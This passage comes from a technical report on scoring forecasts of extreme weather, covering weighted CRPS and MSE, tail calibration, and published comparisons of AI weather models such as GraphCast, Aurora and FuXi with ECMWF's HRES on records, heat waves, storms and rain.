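In many tests of extremes, though, the threshold-weighted MSE is a weak measure of skill. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, with the 95th percentile as the threshold, its expected value is 3.32 for the extremist, 0.0156 for the unconditional forecaster, who always forecasts 0, and 0.0155 for the perfect forecaster. The extremist does far worse than the other two, but the perfect forecaster beats the unconditional one by less than 1%. This gap is small because the score rewards knowledge of the signal only when the signal exceeds the threshold, which happens 0.2% of the time.

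Biegert and colleagues also object that the threshold-weighted MSE still favours forecasts of the mean, as squared error does, so it arguably gives learned models trained on squared error an advantage over physics-based ones.

### Weighted scores for probability forecasts

A forecaster who states probabilities does not have to choose between predicting a flood and predicting none. Let F(z) be the stated probability that the outcome will be at most z. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares F with the outcome y at every level z:

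CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error. The score is proper, which means forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating probabilities they do not believe.

Scoring only the extreme outcomes makes the CRPS improper. Lerch and colleagues show that if an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y, a forecaster who believes the density is g does best by reporting a density proportional to w(y)g(y). If the weight is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the forecaster does best by reporting that an extreme is certain.

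The threshold-weighted CRPS instead puts the weight on the levels z. For upper extremes it is

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, over z > t

Every case counts, including those without an extreme. In the river example, with a threshold of 3 m and a true flood probability of 10%, the expected score depends on the stated probability as follows:

| Stated chance of 5 m | Score without a flood | Score with a flood | Expected score |
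|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 1.80 |

The honest forecast has the lowest expected score. Unlike the threshold-weighted MSE, this score also distinguishes the honest forecast from one that gives the flood no chance.

Lerch and colleagues turned their three forecasters' predictions into probability distributions and repeated the comparison using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. When they computed the CRPS only over outcomes above the 95th percentile, the extremist again scored best, with 0.79 against 0.96 for the perfect forecaster. With the threshold-weighted CRPS, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

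They found the same effect in real forecasts of US inflation and economic growth from 1985 to 2011. Two of their four models predict inflation from its own past values. One keeps its coefficients and the size of its random shocks constant, and the other lets both change over time. These are their scores for inflation one quarter ahead:

| Model | CRPS, all quarters | CRPS, high-inflation quarters only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all quarters |
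|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| Changing | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |

The changing model is better over all quarters but seems worse when only the high-inflation quarters count. On those quarters, all four models even seemed to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead. Only about 10% of the 106 quarters counted as high-inflation, so chance may have contributed to these results. The threshold-weighted CRPS ranked the models similarly to the ordinary CRPS, although the differences between models were generally less significant.

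A different problem with very high thresholds is that they can favour forecasts that understate the chance of extremes. Suppose each case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold and the test set has 100 independent cases. About 90% of such test sets contain no exceedance. In those sets, the threshold-weighted CRPS is lowest, and therefore best, for whichever forecaster gave an exceedance the smallest probability, even if that probability was zero. In a simulation with 100 cases from a fat-tailed distribution, Lerch and colleagues found that as the threshold rose, tests with weighted scores more often favoured the forecast whose tail was too thin.

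They also question how much weighting helps to tell forecasts apart. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the density that a forecast gave to the outcome. If one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares their likelihoods over all cases, as the difference in their logarithmic scores does. In their simulations, the unweighted logarithmic score often identified the better forecast at least as well as the weighted scores did. Weighted scores can still show where in the range of outcomes one forecast is better than another.

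### Recalibrating point forecasts first

Most published tests on extreme weather compare single-number forecasts. In *Towards Fair Comparisons*, Biegert and colleagues convert these to probability forecasts before they score them. They do this separately for each model, variable, grid point and lead time:

1. They subtract each case's threshold from the forecast and the outcome if the thresholds vary between cases.
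2. They assign a probability distribution to each forecast value by isotonic distributional regression. Among all assignments in which a higher forecast never gets a lower distribution, this method finds the one with the lowest average CRPS on the test data.
3. They compute the threshold-weighted CRPS of these distributions and average it over all cases.

The result is the weighted potential CRPS. It depends only on the order of a model's forecasts, because any change that keeps the order leads to the same distributions. Adding 2.5 to every forecast keeps the order, so the extremist and the perfect forecaster have the same potential CRPS. The same holds for a learned model whose forecasts vary too little, as long as higher forecasts still go with higher outcomes.

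The potential CRPS suits a forecaster who corrects the model's output before using it. Suppose a heat warning requires 35 °C and the model predicts 33 °C. If temperatures above 35 °C have often followed forecasts of 33 °C, the forecaster can recognize the danger even though the prediction is below the warning level. The score can mislead someone who uses the uncorrected output, because it does not penalize bias, however large.

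The scores are also called "potential" because the recalibration uses the outcomes of the test itself. With 702 forecasts per grid point, only about seven outcomes lie above the 99th percentile in an average year, so the fit can follow chance patterns in those few cases. To test this, Biegert and colleagues fitted the distributions for two models on data from 2018 and 2019 and applied them to 2020. The ranking at the 1st and 99th percentiles stayed largely the same, but the gap between potential and actual scores generally widened at more extreme thresholds, especially for short lead times.

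They also compared GraphCast's potential scores with the actual scores of GenCast, a related model that issues probability forecasts. The scores were strongly correlated across places and lead times, though the potential scores tended to be slightly lower. This suggests that the potential score is a reasonable guide to where a probability forecast from a similar model would do well.

### Miscalibration and discrimination

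An evaluator can also separate a forecast's bias from its information without leaving squared error. Any average score that favours honest forecasts of the mean splits into three parts:

mean score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always predicts the average outcome, which for the MSE is the variance of the outcomes. Miscalibration is how much the score would fall if the evaluator replaced each forecast value with the average of the outcomes that followed it. Discrimination is the uncertainty minus the score of these recalibrated forecasts, so it measures the information in the forecasts.

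In practice, few forecasts have the same value, so the evaluator has to estimate the average outcome for each forecast value. Biegert and colleagues do this with the pool-adjacent-violators method. It sorts the cases by forecast, and wherever the outcomes fall as the forecasts rise, it replaces neighbouring outcomes with their average. For example, suppose forecasts of 20, 24, 26 and 30 °C have outcomes of 21, 27, 25 and 33 °C. The middle two outcomes are in the wrong order, so the recalibrated forecasts are 21, 26, 26 and 33 °C.

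The original forecasts have an MSE of 5, and the recalibrated ones have an MSE of 0.5, so miscalibration is 4.5. The variance of the outcomes is 18.75, so discrimination is 18.75 − 0.5 = 18.25. With only four cases, the recalibrated forecasts fit the outcomes far too closely. Larger test sets reduce this problem, but it remains a concern in the tail, where cases are few.

The next table gives the expected values for the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. In the last row, the signal plus new noise of the same variance again stands for a single run of a perfect physics-based model:

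| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Extremist | 1 | 0.33 | 6.25 | 6.92 |
| Signal plus new noise | 1 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The extremist has as much information as the perfect forecaster, so their scores differ only because the extremist is miscalibrated. The last row shows that a miscalibrated forecast is not always faulty. The single run simulates the world correctly, but it is not a forecast of the mean, so high values in it are on average followed by lower ones. Biegert and colleagues make the same point about physics-based models, for which this kind of calibration may not be a goal.

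The threshold-weighted MSE splits in the same way, but miscalibration then concerns only cases where the forecast or the average outcome is above the threshold. The split has no useful meaning for the outcome-weighted MSE, because a forecaster would count as calibrated only if each forecast equalled the average outcome given that an extreme occurs. Every forecast would therefore have to be an extreme.

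### What scores cannot show about the tail

Even the best score for probability forecasts can fail to detect a badly wrong tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved this in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) summarise the result in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*: for any proper score, there are forecast distributions with an incorrect tail whose expected score is arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

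The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) may hardly penalize a forecast that greatly exaggerates the chance of an extreme. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster gives this distribution a weight of 99.9% and gives the other 0.1% to a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. The forecast chance of a value above 6 is then about 1 in 3,600, while the true chance is about 1 in a billion. The expected CRPS rises from 0.564 by only 0.000002, too little for any realistic test set to detect, because the increase is proportional to the square of the 0.1% weight.

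Weighting the score does not remove the problem. A threshold of 6 would expose this particular error, but any fixed threshold would miss some other distributions, with a smaller weight on the wrong tail or an error further out. Allen and colleagues prove that using several scores together does not help either. The result concerns the shape of the whole tail, so an evaluator can still test the stated probability of a particular event, such as a temperature above 40 °C, if the test set contains enough cases.

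*Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that forecasts with similar expected scores can have different tails. It adds that evaluating forecasts of rare events can require large samples, even with a suitable score.

### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose to check directly whether the stated probabilities of extremes are right. Their test has two parts. The occurrence ratio compares how often outcomes exceed a high threshold t with how often the forecasts say they should:

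occurrence ratio = P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)]

If rain exceeds 15 mm on 1% of days and the forecasts give this an average probability of 0.5%, the ratio of observed frequency to average forecast probability is 2. For a forecast with a calibrated tail, this ratio approaches 1 as the threshold rises.

The severity check concerns how large the extremes are once they occur. For each outcome y above the threshold, the evaluator computes

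u = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

Suppose a forecast gave a 1% chance of more than 15 mm and a 0.2% chance of more than 25 mm, and 25 mm fell. Then u = (0.998 − 0.99)/0.01 = 0.8, so the forecast put 80% of its heavy-rain probability below the observed amount. If the forecasts are right, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the forecast tail is too thin.

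A forecast needs to pass both the occurrence check and the severity check. A forecaster who halves all the probabilities above the threshold still has the right severity but the wrong frequency. A forecaster who gets the average probability of an extreme right, but assigns the high probabilities to the wrong days, passes the occurrence check and can fail the severity check.

Allen and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of the next day's precipitation at 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, 81,548 cases in all. ECMWF's ensemble of 51 forecasts had badly calibrated tails. The ensemble gives zero probability to any value above the highest of its 51 forecasts. The researchers then corrected the ensemble statistically, once with a logistic distribution and once with a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a fatter tail.

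The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, so an evaluator using only that score would have chosen it. But its tail was too thin, and it failed both tail checks at 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 99th and 99.5th percentiles. The extreme value version was much closer to calibrated in the researchers' plots. In formal tests, it still failed the severity check at 5 and 10 mm and had a borderline result on the occurrence check at 15 mm. These tests assumed independent cases, so they probably overstate the evidence against each method.

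A forecaster who issues the correct long-run distribution every day passes both checks for tail calibration without being able to tell a dangerous day from a quiet one. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest grouping the cases by information available beforehand and repeating the checks in each group. In their simulation with three groups, the long-run distribution failed this stricter test, while a forecaster who used the information passed. Grouping also makes each check less precise, because each group contains only some of the extremes.

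### When misses cost more than false alarms

The threshold-weighted MSE penalises false alarms more heavily than misses, so it may give the wrong ranking when a missed flood leads to deaths and a false alarm wastes a day's work, as Biegert and colleagues acknowledge in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* Suppose a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. A flood warning is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. In the river example the chance is 10%, so the town should prepare, even though the threshold-weighted MSE strongly penalises a forecast of 5 m.

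One solution is to ask for a quantile instead, since Taggart's method also works for quantiles. At each decision level, the score for the quantile at level α penalizes a miss by α and a false alarm by 1 − α, so α = 20/21 penalizes a miss 20 times as much as a false alarm. Forecasters then know in advance that they should issue a high value, and honest forecasts still have the best expected score. But the model has to produce that quantile, and most of the learned weather models in published comparisons issue one number that is closer to a mean or a median.

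For such models, an outcome-selected score is still a useful diagnostic because it shows how far the forecast fell short when a flood came, which matters to someone who builds a barrier or plans an evacuation. But Lerch and colleagues say that using all cases is arguably the only remedy for the dilemma, so the outcome-weighted MSE should not be used to decide which model is better. Reported beside the false alarms, it can show how much a model's behaviour in extreme cases worsens its forecasts on other days.

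Let H, M and F be the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms. Biegert and colleagues report three ratios:

- miss rate = M / (H + M)
- false alarm ratio = F / (H + F)
- frequency bias = (H + F) / (H + M), which is above 1 if the model predicts extremes too often

Here are three invented models tested on the same 10,000 days, 100 of which had a flood:

| Model | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias |
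|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns often | 80 | 20 | 240 | 20% | 75% | 3.2 |
| Warns rarely | 40 | 60 | 20 | 60% | 33% | 0.6 |
| Warns every day | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 0% | 99% | 100 |

The model that warns every day looks best on the flood days alone, but if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, its errors are equivalent to 9,900 false alarms, compared with 640 for the model that warns often and 1,220 for the one that warns rarely. The model that warns often is better than the one that warns rarely if a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A town with evacuation plans and a farmer deciding whether to move some equipment could therefore reasonably choose different models from the same table.

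## What have tests on extreme weather shown about AI forecasting models?

AI weather models usually have lower average errors than HRES, ECMWF's physics-based forecast, but neither is consistently better on extremes. When evaluators score only cases in which a record was broken, HRES usually has smaller errors. When they also count false alarms, the AI models often do better, particularly for forecasts several days ahead. The results also depend on how rare the chosen cases are, the region, and the data used to check the forecasts.

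### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Some of the strongest evidence for HRES comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared it with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. FuXi is a learned model that uses separately tuned networks for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15. The comparison used the monthly records described earlier, relative to ERA5 values from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, the world's land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. With 244,450 grid cells and two forecast times a day, heat records made up about one case in 1,100, cold records one in 5,400 and wind records one in 3,400, so records have hardly any influence on the overall RMSE.

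Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower temperature RMSE than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had a lower wind RMSE than HRES at nearly all lead times. For record heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the lowest RMSE at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and smaller after day five.

The AI models' forecasts were generally too cool during heat records and too warm during cold ones. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, mainly because the bias grew. As the margin increased, HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records, but its forecasts of heat and wind records became slightly too low. The preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), had described HRES's error as nearly constant for heat records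 too.

Some growth in bias is expected. An ideal forecast of the mean that explains 90% of the variance in a normally distributed temperature falls short by 10% of the anomaly on average. That is 1 °C when the temperature is 10 °C above average, and 1.5 °C when it is 15 °C above. But a single run of a perfect physics-based model with the same information would fall short by the same average amount, because its random variations are unrelated to what happens. This effect therefore does not explain why the bias grew faster in the AI models than in HRES.

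Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with data from 2018, with only the largest exceedance per month at each grid point, and with records defined by a 31-day window instead of calendar months. HRES performed best in each version at almost all lead times. Its advantage also appeared in different seasons and climate zones.

The choice of reference data is harder to settle. In the main test, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own starting states. At the times they tested, ERA5 includes observations made up to nine hours after the time it describes, while HRES's starting states include observations made up to three hours after. Because the AI models started from ERA5, they had later observations than HRES, which should have helped them.

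A second test used the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with the HRES analysis as the truth for every model. HRES again had the lowest error on record-breaking events. This comparison may slightly favour HRES, because the analysis is partly based on a recent forecast from the same physics-based system.

### The most extreme 5% of cases

Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, used a lower threshold and found the AI models much more competitive. They compared HRES with the operational GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on 702 start times in 2020. All three models started from the same analysis and were scored against ERA5. They were tested on the hottest, coldest and windiest 5% of values, globally or within a region, and then on the most extreme 1%.

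GraphCast had a significantly lower global RMSE than HRES on the 5% sets for heat, cold and wind at most lead times. Pangu-Weather's RMSE was closer to that of HRES. It was significantly lower only for heat one to three days ahead, and higher for heat and wind at longer lead times.

The best model varied by region. GraphCast performed best in the tropics and the North Pacific for all three kinds of extreme, while HRES was significantly better than both AI models for heat in North America, East Asia and Antarctica. HRES also performed best for cold in Antarctica and in Australia and New Zealand. On the most extreme 1%, GraphCast's results for cold became noticeably worse, both globally and outside the tropics.

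These sets contain many values that are normal for their location, because Olivetti and Messori pooled all places before computing the quantile. The global heat set includes an ordinary summer afternoon in the Sahara but not a 25 °C day in Iceland. Olivetti and Messori point out that the coldest 1% may contain a larger share of Antarctic cases than the coldest 5%, which could explain GraphCast's weaker result.

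They therefore ran a second test with a separate threshold for each grid point. This left only 36 cases per point, and few of the differences were statistically significant. At each point, they compared HRES with the better of the two AI models there, which favored the AI models. HRES still had smaller errors for strong winds in many densely populated areas, including parts of the United States, China and northern India, though most of these differences were not significant.

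Both this study and the one by Zhang and colleagues average squared errors over cases with an extreme outcome. The forecaster's dilemma therefore affects both and cannot explain on its own why they disagree. The studies differ in how rare their cases are, since the most extreme 5% includes many cases much milder than a record. They also use different reference data. Scoring HRES against ERA5 counts any difference between ERA5 and the HRES analysis as forecast error, which matters most at short lead times, when real forecast errors are small.

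Results in an appendix by Olivetti and Messori suggest that the reference data matter a great deal. They started the AI models from ERA5 and scored each model against its own kind of data, as Zhang and colleagues did. HRES was then better on extremes over land at short lead times, and the AI models gradually closed the gap as lead time increased. In the main test, however, the AI models did best at short lead times. The appendix results match the pattern Zhang and colleagues found, even though the threshold for extremes is much lower.

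### Tests of the information in the forecasts

The studies above score the models' forecasts as issued. *Towards Fair Comparisons* (Biegert and colleagues, June 2026) instead uses the weighted potential CRPS, which recalibrates each model's forecasts before scoring them, so bias does not affect the score.

One study tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES on 702 start times in 2020, with ERA5 as the truth. With 29,040 grid points, this gave about 20 million forecast-outcome pairs for each variable and lead time. On monthly records, GraphCast scored better than HRES for temperature, pressure, wind and precipitation at every lead time. Its advantage in precipitation was largest at short lead times.

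The ranking of the models changed little as the threshold rose from ordinary values to records. For values above the 99th percentile, FuXi was the best model in 28.2% of combinations of grid point, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26.3% and HRES in 19.3%. If there were no ties, four equally skilled models would each be best in about a quarter of the combinations, so HRES was behind but still often the best.

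The AI models were trained on ERA5 and started their forecasts from it, so using it as the truth could favour them. Biegert and colleagues therefore repeated part of the test using operational versions of the AI models, with the HRES analysis as the truth, and found broadly the same results. A second limitation is the coarse grid, whose points are 1.5° apart, or about 165 km at the equator. HRES's own grid is much finer, so the conversion may lose some of its local information.

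### Several scores for the same forecasts

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, from October 2026, Biegert and colleagues applied several scores to the same set of forecasts from HRES and operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora. The forecasts covered 708 start times in 2022, at lead times of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 days. All four models started from the same analysis, which also served as the truth. Records were again defined relative to ERA5 values from 1979 to 2017. The main results cover land outside Antarctica on a 0.25° grid.

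Over all cases, HRES had a marginally lower MSE than the AI models one day ahead. After that, Aurora had the best temperature forecasts, followed by GraphCast, which also had the lowest MSE for wind more than a week ahead. On the records, the ranking depended on the score:

| Score | What it measures | Result on records |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-weighted MSE | Errors when a record occurred | HRES generally best at all lead times, Pangu-Weather generally worst |
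| Weighted potential CRPS | Information after recalibration | HRES best at short lead times. Aurora and GraphCast better for cold at medium to long lead times, and Aurora best for heat at ten days |
| Threshold-weighted MSE | Errors beyond the record, including false alarms | Aurora generally best, HRES much worse than the AI models at longer lead times |

The reversal between the first score and the last comes largely from how often each model forecasts a record. This table combines all five lead times. The last two columns give the share of each model's threshold-weighted MSE that comes from misses and from false alarms, and hits account for the rest:

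| Records | Model | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias | Share from misses | Share from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 7% | 86% |
| Heat | Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 60% | 31% |
| Heat | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 28% | 59% |
| Heat | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 58% | 19% |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 | 19% | 65% |
| Cold | Pangu-Weather | 94% | 43% | 0.10 | 82% | 9% |
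| Cold | GraphCast | 70% | 37% | 0.48 | 40% | 35% |
| Cold | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 | 57% | 10% |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 | 15% | 77% |
| Wind | Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 0.18 | 68% | 28% |
| Wind | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 | 59% | 33% |
| Wind | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 | 82% | 6% |

For every 1,000 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast about 1,521, of which 531 were hits and 990 were false alarms. Aurora forecast only 380, with 268 hits and 112 false alarms. HRES caught 263 more records but also gave 878 more false alarms. For a user who acts on these forecasts as they are, HRES is the better choice if a miss is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm, and Aurora is better if it is less. For both cold and wind records, the ratio is about 2.

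Many warning services would consider a missed disaster more than three times as bad as a false alarm. But they could lower the threshold for acting on Aurora's forecasts, which would produce more hits and more false alarms. The table alone does not show which model would then be better, because it contains only one point on each model's trade-off between misses and false alarms.

Biegert and colleagues split the threshold-weighted MSE into miscalibration and discrimination. Discrimination, the information in the forecasts, was similar for all models, although Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. Most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration. For HRES, it rose sharply with lead time and became much larger than for any AI model. Aurora was generally the best calibrated.

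The similar discrimination is weaker evidence at long lead times. A model gains on this measure only when the average outcome following its forecast is beyond the record or similarly extreme. This becomes very rare when the weather is hard to predict, so models with different amounts of information can score nearly the same.

Including the oceans and Antarctica also changes the results. Aurora then has a lower outcome-weighted MSE than HRES for heat records at every lead time, while HRES still has the lower error for cold and wind records. HRES's miss rate for heat records rises from 47% to 84%. Its frequency bias falls from 1.52 to 0.36, which means it forecast too many heat records over land but far too few over the whole globe.

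### Tests of occurrence that still favour HRES

The forecaster's dilemma accounts for part of HRES's lead in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but HRES also led in their tests that count false alarms. One of these tests used precision-recall curves, where recall is the share of actual records that a model forecast and precision is the share of its forecast records that occurred.

A model that forecasts too few records has low recall, but an evaluator can correct this by adding an offset to each forecast. Zhang and colleagues tried offsets from −1.5 to 1.5 times the forecasts' standard deviation and computed precision and recall for each. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast for heat, cold and wind records at all lead times. HRES also had better precision-recall curves than Pangu-Weather and FuXi.

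This result is harder to dismiss than the errors on observed records, because a uniform tendency to forecast too low does not harm a model's curve. The fact that AI models forecast the mean does not fully explain it either. Suppose half the variance is predictable and the outcome is three standard deviations above normal. An ideal forecast of the mean then has an expected squared error of 2.5, compared with 3.0 for a single run of a perfect physics-based model. Both are too low by 1.5 standard deviations on average, but the single run also contains unrelated noise.

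An ideal forecast of the mean should therefore beat such a run even when the evaluator selects only extreme outcomes. If HRES scores better, it may have more information about these events, or the AI models may underestimate the extremes by more than an ideal forecast would. The reference data may also favour HRES, and its tendency to forecast too many heat records over land improves its score there.

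HRES also had the smaller error in cases where both it and the operational GraphCast predicted a record. However, a model that correctly forecasts the mean given its own information may not do best on cases selected this way. If GraphCast predicts a narrow record and HRES also predicts a record, the HRES forecast is further evidence of heat, so the expected temperature can be higher than GraphCast's information alone would imply.

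The designs of the four studies differ in several ways:

| | Olivetti and Messori | Zhang and colleagues | Biegert and colleagues, June 2026 | Biegert and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test years | 2020 | 2018 and 2020 | 2020 | 2022 |
| AI models in the main test | Operational GraphCast and Pangu-Weather | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi | Operational GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, Aurora |
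| Truth in the main test | ERA5 | ERA5 for AI models, own analysis for HRES | ERA5 | HRES analysis |
| Area and grid | Globe, 1.5° | Land without Antarctica, 0.25° | Globe, 1.5° | Land without Antarctica, 0.25° |
| Extremes | Top 5% and 1% | Records since 1979 | Quantiles and records since 1979 | Records since 1979 |

Zhang and colleagues most likely disagree with the June study because of differences in the area, the grid or the method of scoring. Both studies used 2020 as the test year, and both tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, so model versions are unlikely to explain the disagreement. Each study also repeated its main comparison with the HRES analysis as the truth and found largely the same ranking, so the reference data cannot be the whole explanation.

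The October study used the same area and grid as Zhang and colleagues. It found HRES ahead on the weighted potential CRPS at short lead times, where Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap. The two studies therefore give some support to the view that HRES has more information about records over land in the first few days. Their results still differ at longer lead times, since the precision-recall curves show HRES ahead at all lead times.

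Part of this disagreement may come from the corrections each method allows. The precision-recall curves use the same multiple of the standard deviation everywhere. The potential CRPS recalibrates the forecasts at each grid point separately, so it can correct a local error, such as a coast where a model is always too cool. Part of that correction may only fit chance patterns, though. The potential CRPS also depends on how far an outcome went beyond the record, while the curves only count whether it did. Applying both methods to the same forecasts would show how much these differences matter.

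### Heat waves, freezes and storms

It is hard to tell from errors at single grid points whether a model placed a storm correctly or predicted when it would reach land. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a benchmark of actual events from 2020 to 2024. It covers heat waves, major freezes, days with outbreaks of severe thunderstorms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain or snow. The cyclone set has 98 storms, all of which made landfall.

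The benchmark compares forecasts with observations where possible. For heat and cold, it uses hourly temperatures from weather stations. For severe thunderstorms, it uses reports of hail, tornadoes and damaging winds from North America and of hail and tornadoes from Australia. Cyclone tracks come from an international archive, and atmospheric river data come from ERA5.

McGovern and colleagues compared HRES with several AI models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's AIFS. The results varied by hazard and by the property they measured:

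| Hazard | AI models compared with HRES |
|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest heat wave, 2021 | AIFS had a lower error for the highest temperature at all lead times, but no AI model was better for the overnight low |
| Freezes | All models struggled with the lowest temperatures at long lead times, and AIFS improved sooner than the other AI models as the event approached |
| Severe thunderstorms | AI models had a better overlap with the affected area and fewer false alarms on outbreak days |
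| Atmospheric rivers | AI models nearly always matched the area better, but located landfall better only in North America, not in Europe or Australia |
| Tropical cyclones | AI models mostly predicted pressure at landfall better in the Western Hemisphere, but had larger wind errors in the Eastern Hemisphere |

A model can be the best at predicting a heat wave's highest temperature and still be worse at predicting the overnight low, which matters because people cannot cool down if the night stays hot. The Pacific Northwest result also comes from a single event, so it cannot show that AIFS is generally better at heat waves.

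To reduce the forecaster's dilemma, the benchmark includes marginal events, which are less severe cases that a good model should not forecast as extreme. On marginal temperature events, all the AI models had lower errors than HRES. On marginal thunderstorm days, however, they generally predicted too much severe weather. Testing only on outbreak days would not have shown this, because the models looked more precise than HRES on those days.

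The test set has no marginal events for tropical cyclones or atmospheric rivers. Every cyclone in it made landfall, so a model that predicts landfall too often is not penalised for getting storms that stayed at sea wrong. The test period can also overlap with a model's training data. For example, the operational GraphCast was fine-tuned on data up to 2021, so events from 2020 and 2021 would not be an independent test of that version.

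Other research has found AI models better at predicting some properties of storms than others. In their October study, Biegert and colleagues cite several comparisons in which AI models predicted cyclone tracks at least as well as physics-based models. They also cite studies in which AI models persistently underestimated the intensity of cyclones and their strongest winds.

### Extreme rain

Rain forecasts are hard to compare because rain varies over short distances and the models have different grids. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) compared a version of GraphCast with HRRR, a physics-based model widely used in the United States. GraphCast has a 0.25° grid and HRRR has a 3 km grid, so one GraphCast cell covers about 65 HRRR cells at the latitude of New York.

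The study scored 973 forecasts, one per day from January 2022 to August 2024, against rain gauges at US weather stations for up to 48 hours ahead. The thresholds were the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of six-hour rainfall at each location, computed from ERA5 data for 1990 to 2020. If the stations had exceeded these thresholds as often as ERA5 did, each would have had about 39 six-hour periods above the lower threshold and about four above the higher one.

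Loveday and Hertneky took all the cells in a square around each station, treated their rainfall amounts as equally likely outcomes, and scored the resulting probabilities with the threshold-weighted CRPS. Scoring only the cell nearest the station would have put HRRR at a disadvantage, because of the double penalty for small storms that it places slightly wrong.

The size of the square affected the ranking. Larger squares changed HRRR's scores for extreme rain more than GraphCast's. When the squares covered nearly equal areas, HRRR predicted extreme rain better than GraphCast only at short lead times, where it also had better discrimination for heavy rain.

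This differs from the June study by Biegert and colleagues, in which GraphCast's advantage over HRES for precipitation was largest at short lead times. But that study used a different physics-based model, daily rainfall instead of six-hour amounts, and ERA5 as the truth. GraphCast learned from ERA5, which does not directly include rain measurements such as radar data, so a good score against ERA5 may not mean a good score against rain gauges.

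### Probabilistic AI models

Most of these tests used AI models that give one number for each place and time. Newer, probabilistic models produce many possible forecasts, so they can assign a small probability to a record-breaking event. Zhang and colleagues expect these models to have difficulty with records too, because they learn from the same historical data. But Biegert and colleagues conclude from the potential scores that probabilistic AI models should be able to outperform existing physics-based ensembles on extremes.

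In the comparison by Wessel and colleagues, a learned model beat ECMWF's ensemble at forecasting whether a heat record would occur, which supports the second view for heat. Both forecasts in their test are probabilities, so it avoids the problem of judging a forecast of the mean against a single simulated course of the weather. The test covers one year and one kind of record, and the October results for single-number forecasts show that a ranking for heat may not hold for cold or wind.

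## Do models fail on outliers because these are rare or because they lie outside the training data?

Models fail on outliers for both reasons. In the clearest experiment, a weather model trained without strong tropical cyclones failed to forecast the strongest ones, although its average errors hardly changed. Other models have forecast rainfall far beyond the local record, probably because their training data included similar storms from other places. Most outlier test sets cannot separate the two causes, because they contain mainly rare cases within the range of the training data.

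### Four kinds of unusual case

A learned forecaster fits a relation between inputs and outcomes to its training data. A later case can be unusual because its inputs are rare or new, or because the relation has changed. In a hypothetical valley, the soil absorbs the first 50 mm of rain in a day and the rest runs off into the river. The wettest day in thirty years of training data had 48 mm of rain, so the data include no days with runoff.

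| Kind of case | Example | Correct runoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but present in training | 45 mm of rain, as on three days in the training data | 0 mm |
| Beyond the trained range | 80 mm of rain | 30 mm |
| Familiar values in a new place or season | 30 mm in a neighbouring valley, where the soil absorbs 20 mm | 10 mm |
| Changed relation | 30 mm in the same valley after building work, when the soil absorbs 10 mm | 20 mm |

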